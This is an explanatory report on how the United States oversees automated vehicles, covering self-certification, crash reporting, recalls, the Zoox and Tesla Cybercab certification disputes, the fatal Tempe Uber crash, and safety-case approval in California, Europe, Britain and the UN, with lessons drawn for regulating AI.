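# Self-certification, crash reporting and recalls of automated vehicles, and what they teach about overseeing AI

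## Who regulates automated vehicles in the United States, and with what tools?

Automated vehicles are road vehicles in which hardware and software do some or all of the driving. In the United States, the federal government and the states share responsibility for regulating them. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards and oversees the repair of defective vehicles, while the states decide who or what may drive on their roads. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal standards. Once the vehicles are in use, companies must report certain crashes. If the driving software proves defective, they recall it, sometimes by updating it wirelessly.

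The most visible automated vehicles are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, was running them in 15 American cities at the end of October 2026 (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It gave 15 million rides in 2025 and more than 400,000 a week by February 2026. In September, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data used in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard 2026).

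People who work on rules for AI study this record because few others are as long. A company that makes driving software understands it far better than any regulator does and can change it on every vehicle in service within days. Regulators face the same difficulty with general-purpose AI (models, such as chatbots, that people can use for many tasks). *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body with 69 member countries, uses automated vehicles as its test case for regulating AI. It recommends that governments make incident reporting mandatory and warns that the skills regulators need are concentrated in private companies. The comparison is limited because a car does one job and a crash is usually obvious to everyone present.

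### Levels of automation

NHTSA uses the six levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineering society. The examples here come from the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
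| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises at all times | Lane centering combined with adaptive cruise control |
| 3 | Drives within set conditions | Takes over when those conditions end | A system that drives in traffic jams |
| 4 | Drives within set conditions, with no human backup | Nothing | Robotaxi |
| 5 | Drives everywhere | Nothing | None on the market |

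The most important distinction for oversight is between Level 2 and Level 3. Systems up to Level 2 assist a human driver, while those at Level 3 and above count as automated driving systems (ADS), which do the whole driving task within set conditions, such as particular streets, speeds or weather.

Tesla's Autopilot was an early Level 2 system. It steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the person at the wheel is still the driver and must watch the road, ready to brake or steer at any moment. A Waymo robotaxi operates at Level 4. Its passengers don't have to watch the road and aren't at fault if they fall asleep, so the company that builds or runs the system takes on responsibilities that a licensed human used to carry.

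NHTSA's crash-reporting rules also distinguish between ADS and Level 2 systems. According to the agency's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the criteria are stricter for an ADS because of its higher level of automation. Carmakers have put Level 2 systems on millions of vehicles, so the lighter reporting duty applies to by far the more common technology. In earlier rounds of reporting, some companies mistakenly labeled Level 2 systems as ADS, and others did the reverse.

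### Who does what

In American road safety law, the federal government traditionally regulated the vehicle and the states regulated the driver. *A Regulatory Framework for Autonomous Vehicle Deployment and Safety* (Vincent, 2021), by a former chief counsel of NHTSA, explains why automation upsets this division. The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) cover components such as brakes and tires. No standard covered whatever decides when to brake, turn or sound the horn, because that had always been a human being, whom the states tested and licensed. An ADS is part of the vehicle but does the driver's job, so neither the federal standards nor state licensing covered it.

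That gap is still open. By the Congressional Research Service's count, NHTSA had finished one rule on automated vehicles by March 2026, about protecting occupants in a crash, and had ten others unfinished, one of which it planned to withdraw. In June the agency dropped the requirement for foot-operated brakes in automated vehicles, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. Such changes let companies build vehicles without controls for a human, but they do not set a test of how well the software drives. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was still developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. At the end of that month NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to develop performance standards, and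 Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that this should not replace binding rules. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would have created a national framework, but the House left it out of the transport package that it moved through committee in the spring.

Even without a standard for how an ADS drives, NHTSA can require a recall when it finds a safety defect, as it can when a vehicle breaches an existing standard. It has used this power against errors in driving software. But the power only lets it act on faults that have already appeared, so federal control over how an ADS drives mostly begins once the vehicle is on the road.

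States license drivers, write and enforce traffic law, inspect vehicles and set insurance rules. Under federal law, they cannot set their own vehicle standard for an aspect of performance that a federal standard already covers, unless the two are identical. No federal standard covers driving decisions, which has left room for state laws. By February 2026, 43 states had passed laws on automated vehicles. These laws differ on whether a company may carry paying passengers or only test, and on whether a backup driver must sit in the car.

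California divides the regulation of automated vehicles between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants, restricts and withdraws permits to test and deploy them on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission regulates paid passenger service, so a robotaxi company needs its permission too. In August 2026 the commission approved Waymo's expansion into Sacramento and San Diego and across the Bay Area and Los Angeles, 18 counties in all. The commission also collects quarterly figures on rides, miles and collisions, which are the source of Hubbard's numbers.

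The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and issues recommendations. It has investigated several crashes of automated vehicles and may share its findings with NHTSA, but it cannot order a recall or suspend a permit. NHTSA and manufacturers can decline to follow its recommendations.

Events in November 2026 show how state and federal powers work together. The California DMV barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways, and days later Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, an entry in The Machine Record's register of AI incidents, gives the DMV's reasons. Three vehicles had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame, south of San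 Francisco, on separate occasions, and a fourth had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic. Waymo said the fault that let its cars enter closed lanes had caused no collisions or injuries. The DMV could restrict the cars in California, but its permits have no force in the other states where Waymo operates. A federal recall covers the affected software wherever it runs, but does not determine which roads a robotaxi may use.

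### The tools, in the order a vehicle meets them

Under a system dating from the 1966 Safety Act, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet all applicable federal standards, and no official approves the design before sale. A robotaxi built from an ordinary car can meet those standards if it keeps the steering wheel and pedals, and most Level 4 vehicles have reached the road this way. A company that wants to leave out those controls may need an exemption. Zoox, whose robotaxi is unlike a traditional passenger car, received one on July 30, 2026, for 2,500 vehicles over two years, with closer supervision by NHTSA.

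A permit comes next, if the state requires one. California does, and its DMV can attach conditions or later restrict what it has allowed, as it did with freeway driving.

Test reports cover the period before full commercial service. For years, California required companies to report disengagements, the moments in a test when the automated system or the test driver switched the car back to manual driving. It has since dropped that requirement, and its new permit rules of April 2026 revised what companies must report. The federal government has relied on voluntary disclosure at this stage. Since 2017, NHTSA has invited companies to publish descriptions of their own safety measures. By March 2026, 33 companies had submitted one, and 24 of those descriptions were public.

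Crash reporting applies once a system is driving on public roads. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required named companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system (ADS) or Level 2 system was in use within the 30 seconds before the crash.

A crash report, an owner's complaint or a tip from the police may lead to an investigation. NHTSA can demand information from the manufacturer or obtain equipment and examine it. Investigations generally take between 4 and 18 months, according to the Congressional Research Service. A company may have replaced the software version that caused the concern well before the investigators finish.

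The last tool is the recall. The manufacturer notifies owners of a defect or a breach of a standard and supplies a remedy at its own expense. It may start a recall on its own initiative or after pressure from NHTSA. When a company owns the whole fleet and the remedy is new software, it can update the vehicles without bringing them to a workshop.

### When a tool informs oversight

A tool informs oversight if it lets a regulator see a hazard early enough to prevent the same fault from harming more people, judge the hazard's size, and check the fix. A tool may do only some of these things. For example, a single well-written crash report may reveal a hazard that nobody had thought of without showing whether it will recur once a year or once a day.

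Judging size takes a second number, which is exposure: the amount of use in which incidents could have happened. For vehicles the usual measure is miles driven. Suppose a fleet's record looks like this:

Year 1 had 10 crashes in 1 million miles, or 10 per million miles. Year 2 had 20 crashes in 4 million miles, or 5 per million miles.

Crashes have doubled while miles driven have quadrupled, so the crash rate per mile has halved. Someone who saw only the crash counts would conclude that the fleet was getting more dangerous.

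Waymo's recent California figures show why collision counts should be compared with the amount of driving, and how much the result depends on how driving is measured. The company reported 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, while its mileage rose 18 percent to 33.3 million, as Hubbard notes. Collisions per million miles therefore fell about 41 percent, from roughly 10.3 to 6.0, but collisions per ride fell only about 29 percent. The two differ because the share of miles driven with nobody aboard rose from 41.1 to 47.9 percent. The rate per mile is better for judging the risk to pedestrians, since an empty car can hit them as easily as a full one, while the rate per ride is more useful to passengers. Neither rate distinguishes a scratched bumper from a serious injury, because the commission counts any contact. The mix of roads also changed, because Waymo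 had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months and began to return only at the end of July.

California's regulators can at least calculate crashes per mile. NHTSA does not require companies to include their mileage or fleet size with their crash reports, and it warns that one company may report more crashes than another because it runs more vehicles over many more miles. The International Transport Forum recommends that governments collect data on distance driven and the driving environment together with incident reports.

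NHTSA uses a recall query to check whether the remedy in an earlier recall works, which requires evidence from after the repair. It opened one into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on November 9, 2026. The concern was how the vehicles behave around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

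## How does self-certification work, and what does it leave unexamined?

Self-certification is based on the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which lets the federal government set safety standards for new vehicles and bars companies from making or selling vehicles that don't meet them. Nobody approves the design first, so any check by NHTSA comes after the manufacturer has certified the vehicle.

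Self-certification works for ordinary cars because each standard comes with a test. Standard No. 135, on the brakes of light vehicles, is typical. In one of its tests, a driver brings the car to 100 kilometers an hour and presses the brake pedal with a force of 65 to 500 newtons, and the car must stop within 70 meters. The Act requires standards to be objective, which in practice means that two laboratories testing the same car should get the same result. A manufacturer can therefore find out before selling a car whether it would pass if NHTSA tested it.

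The manufacturer doesn't have to run that exact test. It may rely on simulation or engineering analysis if it takes reasonable care, but it can't legally issue a certificate that it has reason to know is false. The manufacturer then attaches a label stating that the vehicle conforms to all applicable federal standards. Basenor's *Cybercab Spotted With Federal Compliance Sticker*, a blog post by a seller of Tesla accessories, describes such a label on Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The word "applicable" is now the subject of a federal investigation.

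Each year NHTSA buys a sample of new vehicles and pays laboratories to test them against some of the standards. If a vehicle fails, the manufacturer normally has to recall the model and may have to pay a civil penalty. At the rates set in 2025, the maximum penalty was about $28,000 per violation, with each vehicle counted as a separate violation, and about $139 million for a related series of violations.

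Buying samples is harder with robotaxis. Amazon's Zoox told NHTSA in its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) that it sells no vehicles to third parties and keeps them all under its own control. Because NHTSA could not buy one from a dealer, it had to go to the company, where it inspected two.

### What a certificate covers

In July 2026 NHTSA exempted Zoox's robotaxi from parts of eight standards, which give a fair idea of what manufacturers certify. According to NHTSA's summary, the eight cover windshield defrosting and wiping, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, glazing and the protection of occupants in a crash. Meeting these standards doesn't show that a car will stop at a red light.

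When it granted the exemption, NHTSA acknowledged that there are "no performance requirements" for an ADS that replaces a human driver, and that it has no authority to demand safer driving when it decides on an exemption. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), which quotes the passage, says the agency can ask, for example, whether the vehicle stops in at least as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal. Rob Grant, a former executive at three automated-driving and ride-hailing companies, told Axios that the ruling would help Tesla certify its own robotaxi, because the quality of Tesla's camera-only driving system would not be central to meeting the standards.

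The 2026 rulemakings don't change this. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* reports that by July the agency had proposed changes to the standards on gear shifting, defrosting and wiping, tire placards and brakes, and had announced plans to revise those on lighting, mirrors and several other matters. The revisions concern requirements that assume a human driver. The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles* explains that the brake proposal, for instance, would drop the pedal requirement for vehicles that only an ADS can drive but keep the stopping distances. In September NHTSA confirmed that the existing standards remain in force until it finishes the work, so the Eno Center was premature in describing the pedal requirement as already gone.

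NHTSA has also begun work on standards for driving behavior through a three-year consortium it announced in July, so a binding standard before 2029 looks unlikely. These standards are hard to write because the Act requires them to be objective. The right way to cross a busy intersection depends on what everyone else there is doing, so it is harder to test objectively than stopping distance, which a laboratory can measure on any suitable track.

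A 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking is the closest thing to a driving test in the federal standards. It requires new cars to brake by themselves when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and 45 mph for a pedestrian. The rule covers only this one driving decision, tested in staged conditions. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reported that in late November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had progressed less than expected.

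### Voluntary self-assessments and the Tempe crash

Since 2017, NHTSA has invited companies to publish safety descriptions called Voluntary Safety Self-Assessments. The agency's guidance that year suggested twelve topics, including the conditions in which the system can drive, how it detects and responds to objects, what it does when something fails, how the company tested it, and how the company protects it from hackers. Companies decide how much to write and need not include test results. NHTSA does not approve or grade the documents, and they follow no common measure of performance, so a reader can't use them to tell which of two systems drives better.

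On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted its own driving system to a Volvo XC90 and put a safety driver behind the wheel. The NTSB reported in November 2019 that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not determine in time that she was crossing the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at her phone.

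The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but attributed much of the remaining blame to how Uber ran its test program. The company had assessed its risks poorly and supervised its safety drivers ineffectively. It also lacked adequate measures against complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. Some months before the crash, it had cut the crew in each car from two people to one. It had no dedicated safety division or formal safety plan. The board also faulted Arizona for insufficient oversight of testing.

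None of this was related to the Volvo's certification. Volvo had certified an ordinary car with ordinary brakes, and the brakes worked properly. The car also came with Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which no federal standard required. Uber disabled it whenever the test system was driving so that the two systems would not interfere with each other.

Uber published its first self-assessment in November 2018, eight months after the crash. When the NTSB reported a year later, only 16 developers had published one, although about 60 companies held permits to test in California alone. The board asked NHTSA to require the assessments from anyone testing on public roads. It also asked the agency to evaluate them, including whether companies had a way to make sure their safety drivers were watching the road.

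The request for evaluation seems the more important of the two. A company with no safety plan can still write a presentable document about safety, and compulsory filing alone would have produced more such documents. An evaluator who asked Uber how it knew its drivers were paying attention might have found the problem. NHTSA has not adopted either recommendation, and the assessments remain voluntary. In July the agency began its first update of the 2017 guidance. The revised topics will include safety management systems, which the NTSB had found deficient at Uber, but guidance is not binding.

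### Who decides that a standard does not apply?

A manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets all *applicable* standards, so someone has to decide which standards apply. The answer is usually clear for an ordinary car. But a company whose vehicle no human can drive might reason that the standard on mirrors does not apply, because it exists to let a driver see behind the car and this car has no driver.

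Zoox certified its robotaxi on June 30, 2022, on a reading of this kind. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), it argued that its AI driver does not rely on the missing equipment to see. NHTSA ordered the company to explain itself that September and opened an audit query in March 2023. It wanted to know whether Zoox had decided that some standards were inapplicable and whether it had relied on "unilaterally developed test procedures", as quoted by Shepardson of Reuters. The two concerns are connected because a laboratory can't press a brake pedal in a vehicle that has none. A company that leaves out the pedal has to devise its own brake test, and NHTSA can then no longer assume that the agency's test would give the same result.

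Zoox argued, reasonably, that NHTSA had left the status of other controls unclear by accepting that such vehicles need no driver's seat and can do without some manual controls. Wipers on a windshield that nobody needs to look through don't obviously make anyone safer. NHTSA held that the standards require hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors whether or not anyone will use them. The text supports NHTSA on brakes, at least, since Standard No. 135 requires a foot control to activate them. There is also a practical reason to side with the agency. If a company could set aside a rule because it judged that the rule no longer served its purpose, the rule would bind only companies that agreed with it.

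In December 2024 NHTSA sent Zoox an inspection report listing multiple apparent breaches of the standards, and shared it with the motor vehicle departments of California and Nevada. In June 2025 Zoox asked for an exemption. It maintained that it had certified its vehicles in good faith and said it expected to keep operating them on public roads in the meantime. NHTSA closed the query on August 4, 2025, 29 months after opening it, and granted an exemption for demonstrations that month. As a condition, Zoox had to remove or cover every statement on its vehicles that they met the federal standards, but it did not have to concede that its reading of the standards was wrong.

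To charge passengers, Zoox needed a different exemption, under a regulation known as Part 555. An applicant must qualify on one of four grounds: financial hardship, testing a new safety feature, developing a low-emission vehicle, or overall safety at least equal to that of a compliant vehicle. NHTSA must also find that the exemption is in the public interest. Zoox applied on the ground of equal safety in August 2025 and, at NHTSA's request, supplied more information about the vehicle, its driving system and its operations. The agency then invited public comments and received 120, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026). The exemption took effect on July 31, 2026, and allows 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

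Under the exemption, NHTSA also issues operational authorizations, which it can widen as Zoox's driving system matures. This gives the agency a continuing say in how Zoox uses its vehicles, which it would not have had if it had accepted the company's certificate. A company that admits its vehicle breaks a rule about wipers therefore comes under closer supervision than one that declares full compliance, even if the two vehicles drive equally well.

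### The Cybercab

Tesla has chosen self-certification, the approach that Zoox abandoned. On September 3, 2026, it put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, after telling NHTSA that it had certified them as meeting all applicable standards. The agency opened audit query AQ26002 the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the query covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, and the agency will examine how much the certification depended on Tesla's own conclusions that certain standards did not apply.

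Tesla had not applied for an exemption. It might not want one because an exemption would cap production at 2,500 a year, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, plans to build Cybercabs by the millions (Axios, *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken*, 2026). The thousand or so Cybercabs covered by the query would have fitted under the cap. *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026) points out that certifying one's own vehicle is the normal procedure, and that the dispute is over whether it covers a vehicle without controls that the standards specify.

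Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026) describes the special order that NHTSA sent Tesla on September 10, a set of 21 requests for information that the company must answer under oath. NHTSA asked which requirements Tesla had decided did not apply, and why, and how a car without a brake pedal satisfies the rule that requires one. It also demanded any information indicating that the vehicles violate a standard, including results from tests that Tesla considered invalid. That last request matters because a company certifying its own vehicles has little reason to volunteer results that count against it.

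Several requests concern temporary controls. NHTSA describes the Cybercab as lacking "permanently attached" controls, which leaves open the possibility that Tesla fitted a wheel and pedals for the tests and then removed them. If Tesla did so, and relied on them to certify the car, it would have to explain how removing them complies with another federal rule, which forbids manufacturers from disabling required safety equipment. NHTSA has not alleged that this happened.

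Tesla asked for eight more weeks to reply, and NHTSA moved the deadline from September 30 to October 30. Rivers (2026) reported on November 6, in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, that the public version of Tesla's response is one sentence stating that the file is confidential business information. NHTSA's public file on Zoox is more useful because it includes Zoox's November 2022 letter answering a similar order. Tesla may have good commercial reasons to withhold test data, but it is harder to justify treating its interpretation of a published regulation as a trade secret. Without that interpretation, nobody outside the agency can judge whether Tesla's argument is sound or whether other companies could use it.

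The fine would probably not trouble Tesla much. At one violation per vehicle, it would be about $28 million for 1,000 Cybercabs. A finding that the cars break the standards would matter more, because Tesla would then have to remedy them, and a brake pedal is difficult to add to a car designed without one. Tesla could also apply for an exemption late, since an interim rule announced in July lets NHTSA extend exemptions to vehicles that a company has already built. Or NHTSA might finish its new brake standard before it enforces the current one. That would not change which rules applied when each car was built, but it would make enforcing the old standard seem rather pointless.

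### The case for self-certification

The most common argument against requiring government approval before sale is that it would slow development. When the Department of Transportation raised the idea for automated vehicles in 2016, the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, objected in *Autonomous Vehicle Developers Should Be Encouraged To Search For Safety* (2016). It compared cars, which take three to four years to develop, with commercial aircraft, which need government approval and take about eight. But by its own account, flight testing and certification take up only one of those eight years, so approval explains little of the difference.

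The evidence on how long it takes to write a standard is stronger. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022), NHTSA first asked in 1991 what rules electric vehicles might need, proposed a standard in 1998 and issued it in 2010. A driving standard written at that pace would describe technology that companies had long since replaced. The center proposes keeping detailed standards for mature equipment and policing new technology through NHTSA's power over safety defects, which the agency can use before anyone is hurt. The United States treats automated vehicles roughly this way today, but a certificate that doesn't cover driving won't help the agency find a defect in the driving software.

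Self-certification also makes it clear who is responsible, because the company that signs the certificate can't defend itself by saying that a government inspector approved the design. American Action Forum expected insurance and lawsuits to play a large part in keeping automated vehicles safe, and noted that Google, Mercedes and Volvo all expected to be liable for crashes. The Tempe case is less encouraging. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within weeks, prosecutors brought no charges against the company, and the safety driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who has worked on self-driving car safety for more than 25 years, told Congress that companies also weaken liability by forcing injured people into private arbitration. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), he proposed that the law hold a "computer driver" to the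 same duty of care as a human one.

NHTSA would need many more engineers to examine every new model before sale. It took 21 months from opening the Zoox query to deliver a report based partly on an inspection of two vehicles, and approvals that slow would hold up the whole industry. Under self-certification, the regulator's checks can still be slow, but the company doesn't have to wait for them. Zoox was able to keep its vehicles on the road during the query. If a certificate turns out to be wrong, the harm from the delay may therefore fall on other road users instead of the company.

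Defenders of self-certification can also point to its long record with conventional cars. American road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to a little over one in recent years. But seat belts, better roads and campaigns against drunk driving contributed to the fall, and European countries, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, have cut their death rates too. The American figures are therefore good evidence that a country can make cars much safer under self-certification, but they do little to show that self-certification is the reason.

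That record also comes from machines that changed little after they left the factory. A certificate refers to the standards in force on the date of manufacture. Suppose a company certifies a robotaxi in January and sends it ten software updates by December. The brakes, lamps and seat belts are the same, so the January certificate is still accurate. The software that drives the car may have changed ten times, and the company has not had to certify any version of it.

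The GW Regulatory Studies Center sees frequent updates as a reason to avoid detailed standards, because a company can sometimes correct a fault within days and should not have to wait for permission. Koopman, on the other side of the argument, expected the updates to overwhelm NHTSA's ability to manage safety through recalls. Both could be right, since a rule that delayed every urgent correction would do harm, and an agency that can't keep track of the versions will struggle to notice when one is worse than the last.

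Koopman would keep self-certification but have companies certify that they follow the industry's own safety engineering standards, which cover how to analyze hazards, test on public roads and protect the software from attack. One of these, UL 4600, is largely his own work, so he is not a neutral judge of it. Still, better enforcement of the existing standards would not make a company formally declare anything about the safety of its driving software. His proposal would, and NHTSA could penalize the company if the declaration were false. The Department of Transportation put forward a similar framework in late 2020. The legal difficulty is that the 1966 Act requires standards to be objective. A laboratory can measure whether a car stops within 70 meters, but whether a company has analyzed its hazards well enough is a matter of judgment.

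## Does approval before deployment tell regulators more?

Regulators learn more about a company's reasoning when they must approve an automated vehicle than they do under self-certification, because they can ask how the company knows its software drives safely. A federal certificate does not cover that question. California asks it before letting a company operate on its roads, and the European Union, Britain and the United Nations have all written rules under which regulators do the same. But the information still comes from the company, and nobody has shown that approval leads to fewer crashes.

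### California's staged permits

California has required permits for automated vehicles since 2014, and on April 28, 2026, it adopted much stricter rules. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to deploy its vehicles commercially. Each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy ones, which weigh more than 10,000 pounds when loaded. A company must therefore complete at least a million test miles before it can put heavy driverless trucks into commercial service.

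The company must drive these miles throughout the "operational design domain", the conditions in which it intends the system to drive, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lets truck companies count up to 400,000 miles per phase driven in other states if they submit the reports that California would have required. A company that later wants to change how it operates may have to test again, for 25,000 miles with light vehicles or 250,000 with trucks. The law firm Covington lists seven kinds of change that require the DMV's permission, including a new level of automation and new days of operation.

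Fifty thousand miles is too few to measure a crash rate. Waymo's California fleet had about six collisions per million miles in the third quarter of 2026, counting any contact. At that rate, a company would expect 0.3 collisions in 50,000 miles and would probably have none. But a fleet that crashed twice as often would also have a better than even chance of having no collisions.

The miles are more useful for finding situations a system can't handle, and that depends on where the company drives them. London and Danks, in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), called a claim of two million accident-free miles "relatively uninformative" without details of the conditions. They proposed staged approval modeled on drug trials. Tests would progress from easy conditions to hard ones, and developers would deliberately look for the point of failure. California has adopted the stages, but it sets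 one mileage total for the whole operating domain, so a company could do most of its testing on the easiest roads.

The DMV can grant a deployment permit only if it is satisfied that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. Covington points out that the rules don't define that phrase. Much therefore depends on the safety case, the other document the company must submit.

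### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices use them too. Suppose a company wants its robotaxi to drive at night on roads with a 45 mph limit. One small part of its safety case might look like this, with invented test results:

| Part | Content |
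|---|---|
| Claim | The vehicle stops for a pedestrian who is crossing in plain view at night, away from a crosswalk. |
| Argument | At 45 mph the vehicle needs about 44 meters to stop: 10 while the software reacts for half a second, and 34 while the brakes work. The software recognizes pedestrians from farther away than that. |
| Evidence | In 1,000 night runs on a test track, the software recognized a moving dummy at 60 meters or more every time. |
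| Doubt | None of the dummies was pushing anything. The software may take longer to recognize a person with a bicycle. |

Engineers call this kind of doubt a defeater. The claim could be false even if every figure in the table were correct. The company would have to test with bicycles, lower the vehicle's speed or make a narrower claim. The example resembles the Tempe crash, in which Uber's software kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road.

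California requires the safety case to cover five areas: functional safety, "safety of the intended function", AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. Functional safety concerns what happens when a component fails. Safety of the intended function concerns whether the design can cope when nothing has failed, and includes the bicycle problem. Some commenters objected that this scope was broader than industry definitions, such as the one in UL 4600, but the DMV kept it.

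The California DMV asks for a "comprehensive description" of the safety case that explains how the evidence supports it, rather than for all the evidence. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full evidence may be highly technical and voluminous. The department recognizes that no single safety standard exists for an ADS, so it wants companies to say which standards and methods they applied and does not prescribe one. It deleted the word "completed" from its definition because a company has to keep refining its safety case for as long as the system is in use.

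These reasons are sensible, since a motor vehicle department could not work through every test log of every applicant. But a description helps least with the kind of doubt in the table. The company might accurately report 1,000 successful night tests with pedestrian dummies, and a reviewer would have to think to ask about bicycles to learn that the tests included none. The DMV can demand more information and consult outside experts, but whether it does depends on how good its reviewers are.

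### Approval in Europe and Britain

In the European Union, a national authority approves each vehicle type after tests and inspections, rather than letting the manufacturer certify its own design. The approval is valid in every member state. Commission Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which took effect in 2022, extends this process to fully automated vehicles. The authority reviews the company's safety concept, audits how it manages safety, and has the vehicle tested on tracks and roads. As first adopted, the regulation covered only small production runs, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 of a type per year. Member states still decide where approved vehicles may operate, so a robotaxi company may also need local permission.

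Most European vehicle rules build on United Nations regulations. On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems. A manufacturer must use a safety case and a safety management system to show that its driverless system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum's minutes, published by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, describe the draft rules as relying more on the safety case, the safety management system and monitoring of vehicles in service than on conventional tests.

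The forum adopted the rules in two forms because its members regulate cars differently. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval. Governments have six months from the official notice to object, so it can't enter into force before the last week of December 2026. After that, a country that applies the regulation must generally accept approvals granted by the others, so one authority's misjudgment of a safety case could put a vehicle on roads in many countries. The other form, a Global Technical Regulation, is also open to countries that use self-certification, including the United States, which can decline to adopt it. The FIA, a federation of motoring organizations, welcomed both in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but said they should not be taken as "the definitive validation of this technology".

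Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, as CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* explains. This is a higher bar than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The government will apply the standard through a statement of safety principles. It published a draft with ten principles in June 2026 and took comments until September 9. Officials will use the final version to authorize vehicles and to evaluate fleets every year, according to a summary of Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

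The Act also creates what lawyers call a duty of candor. A company commits a crime if it gives the authorities false safety information or withholds information that it had to provide, and the offense is more serious if someone is then killed or badly hurt. Companies choose what to put in their safety cases, and the duty addresses that weakness. If the company in the example had run the bicycle test, seen the software fail and hidden the result from officials who required it, its managers would risk prosecution, but the duty would not help if nobody had run the test.

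Britain has not yet used most of this system. The first parts to take effect cover permits for automated taxi and bus services, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*, and the government expects the full framework to be ready by late 2027.

### Federal proposals for safety cases

NHTSA came closest to this approach in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, when *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary scheme known as AV STEP. An independent assessor would have reviewed each applicant's safety case, and the applicant would have given NHTSA a summary of the results. NHTSA would then have set conditions, received regular reports and published much of what it learned. The scheme had one level for vehicles with a trained person ready to intervene and another for vehicles without one.

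NHTSA wrote that available test methods "cannot conclusively determine" whether an ADS is safe, and that admission to the program would not be an assurance of safety. Admission would have meant that the company had followed well-documented engineering processes and had the people and resources to deal with problems. The public might assume more than that from the word "approved", but NHTSA would still have learned more than it does from self-certification, which covers equipment such as brakes and wipers.

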